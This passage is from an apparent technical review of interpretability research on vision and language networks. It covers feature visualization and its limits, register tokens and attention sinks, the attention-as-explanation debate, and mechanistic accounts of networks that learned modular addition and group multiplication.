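Elimination could also explain part of the advantage of photographs over synthetic images, if it is easier with weakly activating photographs than with weakly activating synthetic images. It cannot explain all of the advantage, because Borowski's participants who saw only one strongly activating image could not use elimination and still did better with a photograph.

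### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

Because of these results, the newest methods make synthetic images more like photographs. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing an activation. They collect reference photographs from one class or, for a hidden unit, small crops that activate it strongly. They run these and the synthetic image through the network and, for each channel in several layers, sort the activations by size. They then adjust the synthetic image until its sorted activations match those of the photographs.

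Görgün and colleagues' method matches the activations of a synthetic image to those of real photographs. This discourages repeating patterns, such as forty dog noses, which would give far too many high activations. But the matching could also reproduce irrelevant background, such as the lawn behind a dog. For hidden units, the method therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit.

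VITAL's results look much better by several measures. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 percent of the VITAL images made for it to the intended class, but only 29 percent of the MACO images. MACO's low figure is striking because the method optimizes its images for that class.

A study with 58 participants compared VITAL with other methods in three parts. In the first two, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well an image fitted a given word, and how well an image for a hidden unit fitted photographs that activate the unit. In the third, they described an image in their own words without knowing its class. VITAL did best in all three. For the third part, a language model compared each description with the true class name, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

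Describing an image without a hint is hard, and the improvement is large, but recognizing the class in a picture is not the same as learning something about the network. The second part is even weaker evidence, because participants judged how closely the images resembled strongly activating photographs, and VITAL builds its images to resemble them. A multiple-choice test modelled on the one by Fel and colleagues also favoured VITAL. None of these comparisons included the baseline that had beaten the older methods, which was showing people the photographs themselves.

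### Confidence without accuracy

A clear picture can also make people overconfident. Colin and colleagues examined this in their main experiment, which replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. They used features found by sparse autoencoders in six transformers trained on images. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where in the photographs it was active.

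In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and one on the most active spot scored 100. In the other task, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

| Network | Locating the feature | Same clicks, other heatmap method | Confidence (1 to 5) |
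|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 3.68 |

ViT-B and ViT-S learned from labelled photographs, CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text, and the two DINO networks from images alone. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which other researchers have treated as a good example of an interpretable network, but they were worst at locating those features. Their descriptions of DINOv2's features agreed less than those for any other network.

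The exact ranking is fragile. SigLIP was only 0.4 points ahead of DINOv2, and it comes last when a different heatmap method is used to determine where a feature was active. It is safer to conclude that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy than that the two were inversely related, since ViT-B came first in locating features and second in confidence. Average confidence also varied little between the networks, and the ratings come from the description task, not from the clicks. In Borowski's experiment, however, people were both more confident and more accurate with photographs.

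The type of feature seems to matter more to participants' performance than their confidence does. Participants did better on networks whose features are active in a small part of the image, which gives the viewer something definite to point at. This finding is also tentative because there were only six networks. Participants always saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the experiment cannot show which of the three made them overconfident.

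### Do synthetic images take the same route through the network?

The human experiments measure what viewers learn. Researchers can also test, without viewers, whether a network processes synthetic images the way it processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) began by showing that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualizations almost at will while barely changing its accuracy on photographs. That requires deliberate tampering, so they then tested whether an unaltered InceptionV1 processes the two kinds of image alike.

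They used the units of the last layer because each is known to represent one class. If the synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In each layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the same units are among the most active for both. They compared two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with the synthetic image for its class.

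On the scale used for the results, 1 is the similarity between the activations for two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity for photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a synthetic cat as to those for a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

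Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a synthetic image may differ from a photograph in colour and texture, and so may activate the early layers differently. But earlier work had found units for parts of objects in the middle layers, and a good picture of a cat should activate those units.

This is a serious result, but shared backgrounds could explain part of it. Photographs of cats share sofas and carpets as well as paws, and these backgrounds also make their activations more alike. An image that showed only the causes of the "cat" score would rightly leave out the sofa, which would lower its similarity to the photographs. That could explain a score below 1, but a score near 0 is much harder to explain this way. The check also covers only one method, one network and the units furthest from the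 pixels, so it shows little about the curve detectors, which are much closer to the input and for which the Circuits researchers had other evidence.

VITAL would presumably do better on this check, because it makes the activations in earlier layers resemble those that photographs produce. Part of that improvement would come from optimizing for something close to what the check measures.

### What a maximum can guarantee

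Geirhos and colleagues proved a theorem that limits how much a better method can help. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualization, which gives the user the image with the highest possible activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations. The user then has to predict f(x) for a new image x and may use any rule.

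A rule that uses no pictures and always predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that f is a neural network. For every rule and every unit, there is another unit with exactly the same visualization for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

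The result still holds if the user also knows that the network was trained in the ordinary way, that f is piecewise linear (as in ReLU networks), or that f never decreases when a pixel value increases. For these functions, the user cannot even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the highest activation or to the lowest.

Two units with two pixels each are enough to see why:

f = 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂

g = 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₂

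Consider two units, f and g, that each take a two-pixel image as input. Each has its highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white and its lowest, 0, when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, f returns 0.9 and g returns 0.1. Even though both functions are simple, a reader can't tell from the visualizations alone which unit is which.

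The theory gives a guarantee in only a few cases. One is a single-pixel image and a unit whose response is a straight line, because the two ends then determine everything in between. Another is a unit whose activation never changes. If the user knows that the unit's response f changes only slowly between similar images, the visualization can at least show whether f(x) is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

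The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it does not contradict the 82 percent in Borowski's experiment. The units of a trained network are not arbitrary functions, and viewers know a lot about what photographs contain. But the theorem does rule out relying on the picture alone. Similar reasoning seems to apply to photographs chosen only for their extreme activations, which fits the sharp fall in accuracy when the 2023 study used slightly less extreme ones. An advantage of photographs is that one can also look at those with middling activations, as *Feature Visualization* had already noted.

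Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualizations a useful tool for analysing what hidden units represent. They recommend using them alongside photographs and other methods to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) is a good example of such exploration and predates most of this criticism. To get an overview of a whole layer instead of one unit at a time, the researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position in each photograph. They used UMAP to arrange these million lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a synthetic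 image for each average. They also estimated which classes the activations in each cell supported.

The map of a middle layer has regions of fur, water, text, fruit and people. The researchers also made maps that compare two classes. In the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the images that favoured the shark looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The researchers suspected that the network was using the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

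If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. Pasting a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's first answer to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

A single photograph is weak evidence, so the researchers tried ten patches of this kind, for various pairs of classes, on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the network's answer to the class they had predicted in about 2 of 5 cases, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. Because any patch hides part of the original object, they also compared these patches with patches of random noise.

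The maps also gave some idea of how strong an effect would be. A patch of noodles was supposed to make the model classify a frying pan as a wok, but the noodle images lay nearer the middle of that map, where the two classes differ less. The noodle patch was less effective than the others.

Carter and colleagues caution that many pairs of classes reveal no such patch, that they tested only one network, and that patches a computer optimizes directly are far more reliable. The layout of an atlas also depends on the settings of the projection. The synthetic image was not the only clue, since the estimated class scores for the same activations also pointed to baseballs. But the researchers did not know that such patches existed until they saw the atlas, and pasting in a baseball was a test that could have failed.

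## Unexpected bright spots in the activation maps of transformers

Plotting a network's raw activations can reveal things nobody was looking for, because it doesn't require choosing a unit first, as feature visualization does. Such plots showed that many transformers, including both image models and language models, have a few activations that are far larger than the rest.

### Patches and attention maps

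A vision transformer starts by cutting an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes where the patch was. It adds one more token, called CLS, which corresponds to no patch and ends up summarizing the whole image. (In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words.)

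The tokens pass through a stack of layers and exchange information in each one through attention. For each token, the network uses query and key matrices to score every token against it. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives a weighted average of all the tokens' information. Each layer has several sets of these matrices, called heads, that work in parallel. An attention map usually shows the CLS token's weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads, as brightness on the grid of patches.

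### Bright spots on empty background

The attention maps of DINO, a 2021 vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, highlight the main objects in an image. The LOST algorithm uses DINO's activations to find objects in unlabelled photographs. DINO's successor, DINOv2, did well on other tasks but surprisingly badly with LOST. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports isolated bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often on empty background. DeiT-III, trained on labelled photographs, and OpenCLIP, trained on captioned images, had similar spots.

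The maps showed where the unexpected bright spots were, but not what they were for. Darcet and colleagues next measured each patch's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had norms below 100, but the bright spots, 2.37 percent of patches, had norms above 150. The high norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

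A plot of where the high-norm patches occurred in the image also showed vertical stripes. These came from aliasing, which Zeiler and Fergus also saw in AlexNet. During training, the DINOv2 code shrank a 16-by-16 grid of position information to 7 by 7 without smoothing it first. Correcting this removed the stripes but not the patches.

To find out what the patches contained, the researchers trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict various things from a single token.

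| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (correct) | 41.7 percent | 22.8 percent |
| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the image (correct) | 17.1 percent | 79.1 percent |
| ImageNet class of the image (correct) | 65.8 percent | 69.0 percent |

The high-norm patches contained less information about their own part of the image and more about the whole, although the difference on ImageNet was small. They also tended to look like their neighbours, so the network lost little information by discarding their content. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large networks learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them to store and process information about the whole image.

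### Spare tokens

If this is right, a network that can store information elsewhere should not store it in its patches. The researchers retrained the models with four extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. The high norms moved into the registers and the bright spots disappeared. One register was enough to remove the spots, and four increased computation by less than 2 percent.

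Adding registers to DINOv2 raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 84.3 to 84.8 percent and its score for labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to from 46.6 to 47.9. The error in estimating depth fell from 0.378 to 0.366. LOST improved much more. On one standard collection of photographs, it located an object correctly in 55.4 percent of the images, up from 35.3 percent, though the original DINO had reached 61.9 percent. Registers also helped LOST with DeiT-III, but with OpenCLIP the figure fell from 38.8 to 37.1 percent.

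Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this work in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model but also found high-norm patches in several small models, so size alone does not explain them. In a somewhat smaller DINOv2 model, some bright spots in the attention maps were on patches with an ordinary norm. In PVT, a transformer that reduces the image's resolution in stages, high-norm patches were worse than ordinary ones for recognizing the image's class (63.5 against 69.3 percent). A bright spot is therefore not reliable evidence that a network is using a patch for storage.

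### Four enormous numbers in a language model

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) plots the activations of language models as landscapes, with the tokens along one axis, the entries of each token's activation vector along the other, and the size of the activation as height. The landscape for LLaMA2-7B is almost flat apart from a few spikes. Of roughly 40,000 activations for a short text, at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,000, some 10,000 times the median.

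The spikes always occur at the same two positions in the list, 1415 and 2533, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

To test whether these four numbers matter, the researchers set them to zero in the layer where they first appear. The model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, became too large to compute. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. When the researchers instead set the massive activations to their average over many texts, accuracy was 68.94 percent. The model's performance depends on these numbers, but they carry almost no information about the particular text, so they effectively act as a bias.

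The collapse does not happen in every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA2-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They could not find a clear sign that distinguishes models that collapse from those that don't. Plots of Falcon-2-11B also show massive activations, so a spike in a plot does not show that the model depends on it.

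Sun and colleagues also applied the averaging test to registers, replacing every register's activations in every layer with averages over 10,000 photographs so that the registers could no longer store anything about the individual image. The largest DINOv2 model with registers still classified 87.0 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as before, and the accuracy of three smaller ones changed by at most 0.2 points. This is strong evidence that the network doesn't need registers to store information about the image, at least for classification. Darcet's probes had shown that high-norm tokens contain such information, but this doesn't establish that the network uses it.

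### Attention sinks

In LLaMA2-7B, the tokens with massive activations also receive most of the attention from layer 3 onwards. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had already used the term "attention sink" for tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. To save memory, they tried keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long text, but once the first tokens were dropped, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which suggests that their effect depends mostly on their position rather than their content.

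Xiao and colleagues trace this to softmax, whose weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant. Suppose a head compares a token with ten tokens and gives each a score of 0. Each then gets a weight of 0.1, and the token receives a mixture of information from ten irrelevant tokens. If the first token scores 7 instead, it gets 99 percent of the weight. As long as it contributes little, or always the same thing, the head is in effect switched off. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. Consistent with this, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks do not appear in models of up to a billion parameters when softmax is replaced with a function whose weights need not add up to 1.

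Massive activations help produce attention sinks through normalization, a step before attention that rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard size. If two numbers in a list are enormous, rescaling shrinks all the others almost to zero. The lists for different words with the same two large values then become nearly identical, which gives the attention heads a fixed target.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested whether sinks and massive activations depend on each other by training variants of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

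| Variant | Sink ratio (how common sinks are) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 46.0 percent | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7 percent | 520 | 9.8 |
| Another function in place of normalization | 61.0 percent | 153 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable gate on the output of attention | 4.5 percent | 202 | 10.0 |
| Trained to predict only after long stretches of text | 13.0 percent | 38,470 | 10.1 |

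Massive activations can disappear while sinks remain, or grow while sinks become rare. None of these changes made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Removing massive activations from a trained model may make it collapse, but a model trained differently does not need them.

The gate lets a head reduce its own output depending on the text. Adding it makes the sinks largely disappear, which supports the idea that sinks serve the same purpose as the gate. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) had reported the same effect in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The experiment with long stretches of text suggests that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers a compatible explanation, that sinks keep the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

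The origin of the massive activations is less settled. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces them to one or two early feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) that strongly amplify one pattern of activations. Single weights with very large effects contribute to this. In the models it examined, more than 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first in a text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports instead that a single number in the input to such a block controls whether they appear, and that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

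### Moving the spots

Retraining a large vision transformer with registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that create the high norms and found that fewer than ten in one layer of OpenCLIP were consistently very active on the affected patches. They could move the bright spots to any patches they chose, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the activations of such neurons to those patches and setting them to zero everywhere else. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

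They then added one blank token to the trained network and moved the high norms to it. With DINOv2, LOST's success rate rose from 32.2 to 53.8 percent, close to the 56.2 percent of a model trained with registers, and ImageNet accuracy did not change. Switching the neurons off instead lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20 percent. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) describes a method that adds registers to an existing network and retrains only a small part of it.

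Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to test the claim that high-norm patches lose their local content. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it, and this happened on 50.5 percent of the test images. When the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, it happened on only 7.5 percent, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image. This is much better evidence than the original maps, because the claim predicted the result of an intervention.

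Even without the spots, a map can be misleading about where the object is. When Jiang and colleagues compared attention maps with the outlines of objects, DINOv2 trained with registers did better on one measure but worse on the overlap between the bright area and the object. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports that the patch most similar to the CLS token lay within the box around the main object in only 42.7 percent of images for a standard vision transformer and 41.5 percent for one with registers, compared with 68.4 percent for a convolutional network. Covering more than half of the image, starting with the most similar patches, did not reduce accuracy. Shi, Yu and Yang suggest that the network spreads information about the object into the background from early in training. If so, the network can use information held at a patch whose own pixels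 it does not need.

### Attention as an explanation

Before anyone studied these spots, people often used attention weights to explain a network's decisions, assuming that the words with the highest weights mattered most. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on language tasks in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that the weights often did not correlate with importance measured by gradients, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces an example in which a network reads that John and Sandra each travelled to the garden and has to answer where John went. Shifting the network's attention to an irrelevant word hardly changed its output.

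Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights substituted afterwards are not a real alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They then gave a simpler network either the original weights or the new ones as a fixed guide to the words. The original weights helped it and the new ones did poorly, so the original weights did contain useful information about the words.

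This reply shows that attention weights are not arbitrary, but not that they reliably rank inputs by influence. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reports that the highest weights usually had more influence on the decision than lower ones, but that in many cases setting them to zero had little effect.

This dispute did not address attention sinks, the tokens that receive most of the attention. In LLaMA2-7B, these tokens are important, since the model's performance collapses without their massive activations. But those activations are nearly the same for every text, so a high attention weight on such a token cannot explain why the model gave one answer instead of another.

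## The weights of a small network that learned to add

An explanation of a network that does arithmetic can be compared with an exact method, which nobody can write down for answering questions or recognizing whales. In addition modulo 113, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7.

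Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

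### Adding by turning

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The two angles add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, so the result is 1 o'clock, the remainder when 10 + 3 is divided by 12.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and add two angles with these identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

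sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

The cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.866 for 10 o'clock, and 0 and 1 for 3 o'clock. The formulas give 0.866 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30 degrees.

The numbers can also go round the circle in a different order. At a frequency of 5, each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, which puts 10 at 60 degrees, 3 at 90 and 1 at 150, so the angles for 10 and 3 still add up to the angle for 1. For addition modulo 113, the number a has an angle of 360·k·a/113 degrees at frequency k.

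The network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of a combined angle, which is the angle of a plus the angle of b minus the angle of c. The right answer scores 1, but at frequency 1 the numbers on either side of it score 0.998, which is much too close. Adding the scores from several frequencies solves this. Nanda's network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

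### Five frequencies out of 56

The first weights in the network are the embedding, a table that turns each of the 113 numbers into a list of 128 values. A direct picture of this table is hard to read because a column can mix waves of several frequencies, which looks much like noise. The order of the 128 columns is also arbitrary, like the order of neurons in a layer, although the task fixes the order of the 113 rows.

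Nanda and colleagues used the row order by applying a Fourier transform to each column, rewriting its 113 numbers as a constant plus waves of 56 different frequencies. They then plotted the total strength of each frequency across all columns. Only six of the 56 stood out, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. A control plot made from random weights would be roughly flat. Reordering the columns doesn't change the plot, which avoids one of the main problems with pictures of weights.

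The five frequencies also dominated the weights from the neurons to the scores. The researchers drew one neuron's activation for every pair of inputs as a grid of 113 by 113 cells, which showed a regular pattern with a frequency of 42. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using the sines and cosines of one frequency explained at least 85 percent of the variation in activation.

### Removing frequencies

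Regular patterns could still be a by-product of training that the network does not use. To test this, the researchers removed frequencies from the output scores one at a time. The loss rose significantly when they removed any of the five, but not when they removed any other. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent, though this was a small absolute change because the loss was already only 0.00000024.

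A test on the neurons' activations is more convincing. Ten directions in the activations correspond to the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing only these ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

The network clearly depends on these frequencies, but it is harder to tell from such tests exactly how it combines them, and researchers later disagreed about this.

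### What changed before the jump

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the wave method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five are removed, and it stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers.

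| Passes through the training data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | begins to fall | rises | still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network first memorized the training pairs. Over about 8,000 further passes it built up the wave method, though the test loss barely reflected this. Test performance jumped when the network lost what it had memorized. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In their account, this favours the wave method because it needs smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data, test performance improved without the delay.

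So a sudden jump in accuracy can come from a gradual change in the weights, at least on this task. Other sudden changes in training may have other causes. The two measures follow five frequencies that can be identified only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards but had no general way to predict when it would happen.

The random starting weights may explain why the network uses these five frequencies and not others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network without attention that adds modulo 23. Their picture of its weights after a Fourier transform has a row for each neuron, and each row has one large value, at that neuron's frequency. They proved, for a simplified version of the network, that one frequency in each neuron grows exponentially faster than the rest during training.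 A frequency has an advantage if it is strong in the random starting weights and if its waves in the incoming and outgoing weights happen to be well aligned.

He and colleagues also explain how the neurons work together. Each neuron alone gives a noisy signal, but the neurons that share a frequency have waves whose shifts are spread evenly round the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds their contributions.

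### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method of adding angles the Clock. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and closely compared two of them, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that both inputs always counted equally. When they plotted the embeddings using PCA, the numbers lay on circles in both networks.

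The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, as the identities above show, and ordinary attention can do this but fixed attention cannot. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the second network used another method, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle.

On the 12-hour clock, the average of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. The average of 12 and 1 is at the same angle but further from the centre, and the average of 5 and 8 is in the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 1 o'clock, and their averages lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the other answers has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest to the average. It must treat the two ends of a line alike, which requires an absolute value, and two ReLU neurons can compute that, as in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

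The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The averages of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness, with w as the angle between one number and the next:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that two numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

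| Measurement | Ordinary attention (Clock) | Fixed attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly the score responds to changes in the two inputs' embeddings | 33.36 percent | 99.37 percent |
| Distance irrelevance: near 0 if the right answer's score depends mainly on a − b, higher if it does not | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100 percent | 91.4 percent |

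With each embedding reduced to a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. This is good evidence that the two networks behave differently, because the formulas predicted which sums would go wrong.

A plot of the embedding would not have shown any of this. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in the study had circular embeddings. Others had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

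### Two readings of the same weights

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine rearrangements. These networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements form a mathematical group, as do the numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113.

Matrices can represent the elements of any group, so that combining two elements becomes multiplying two matrices. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two and compares the product with each possible answer. Two families of matrices explained nearly all of the embedding weights. When the researchers removed the products for the more important family from the neurons' activations,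 the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They made a histogram of the values that one neuron received from its first input, before the ReLU. The values fell into a few narrow clusters, each of which matched a coset. A coset is a set of related rearrangements, such as all those that send the first object to the fifth place. In their account, each neuron helps to rule out a particular coset, and the network finds the answer by elimination.

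They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in one trivial case where the matrices are single numbers, and argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. Removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. If the coset account is right, a neuron only has to distinguish zero from anything else, which an absolute value does better than a ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value in the trained networks reduced the average loss from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth.

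Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described real properties of the weights, and that every network they examined had both properties. But neither account fully specified how the neurons work together, so Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed one that includes both properties.

The researchers compared explanations by turning each into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. Trying every input would give the exact accuracy, but a program based on a good explanation should prove a high minimum with much less work. Across 100 networks, the program based on cosets never guaranteed more than 0 percent. The one based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It could guarantee nothing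 for roughly half of the 100 networks, many of which departed from the account in ways the researchers could identify.

A guarantee of 0 percent does not refute the coset account, because the program has to use the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues raised a more serious problem when they repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method and got results in the same direction. An intervention can therefore turn out as predicted even when the explanation behind the prediction is wrong, so a useful check is whether a rival explanation would have predicted the same result.

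### One description for both methods

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are not so different. It compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in both sets.

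A prime such as 113 cannot be split up in this way, but the researchers argue that networks do something similar. Each frequency arranges the numbers differently around a circle, and a neuron is active for numbers that are close together on its frequency's circle. A few frequencies together are therefore enough to single out the answer. The researchers calculate that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number found in trained Clock, Pizza and simpler networks fitted this well.

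In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two networks published by Zhong's team, one of each kind. They plotted the neurons instead of the embedding. For each network, they took all the neurons with one frequency and applied PCA to their values before the ReLU. Both plots showed the same filled disc, the shape expected from a Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and they concluded that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not occur naturally.

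That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers also applied Zhong's two measurements to their new networks. Neither measurement always distinguished the two kinds of network, but gradient symmetricity still differed clearly between them. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also had an extra component of the kind the Clock would produce. The networks seem to have much more in common than the two names suggest. Whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail one ignores, and McCracken and colleagues deliberately ignore how the weights carry out each step. They also suggest that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, which would connect this work with the dispute over rearrangements, but they have not tested the many groups between addition and rearrangements.

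### Knowing the basis in advance

All these teams knew what kind of pattern to look for. Mathematicians have long used waves to analyse addition on a circle, and representations and cosets are standard tools for studying groups. Stander and colleagues could check each neuron against all 156 subgroups of the group of rearrangements of five objects. Even the discs appeared only after the researchers used a Fourier transform to sort the neurons by frequency.

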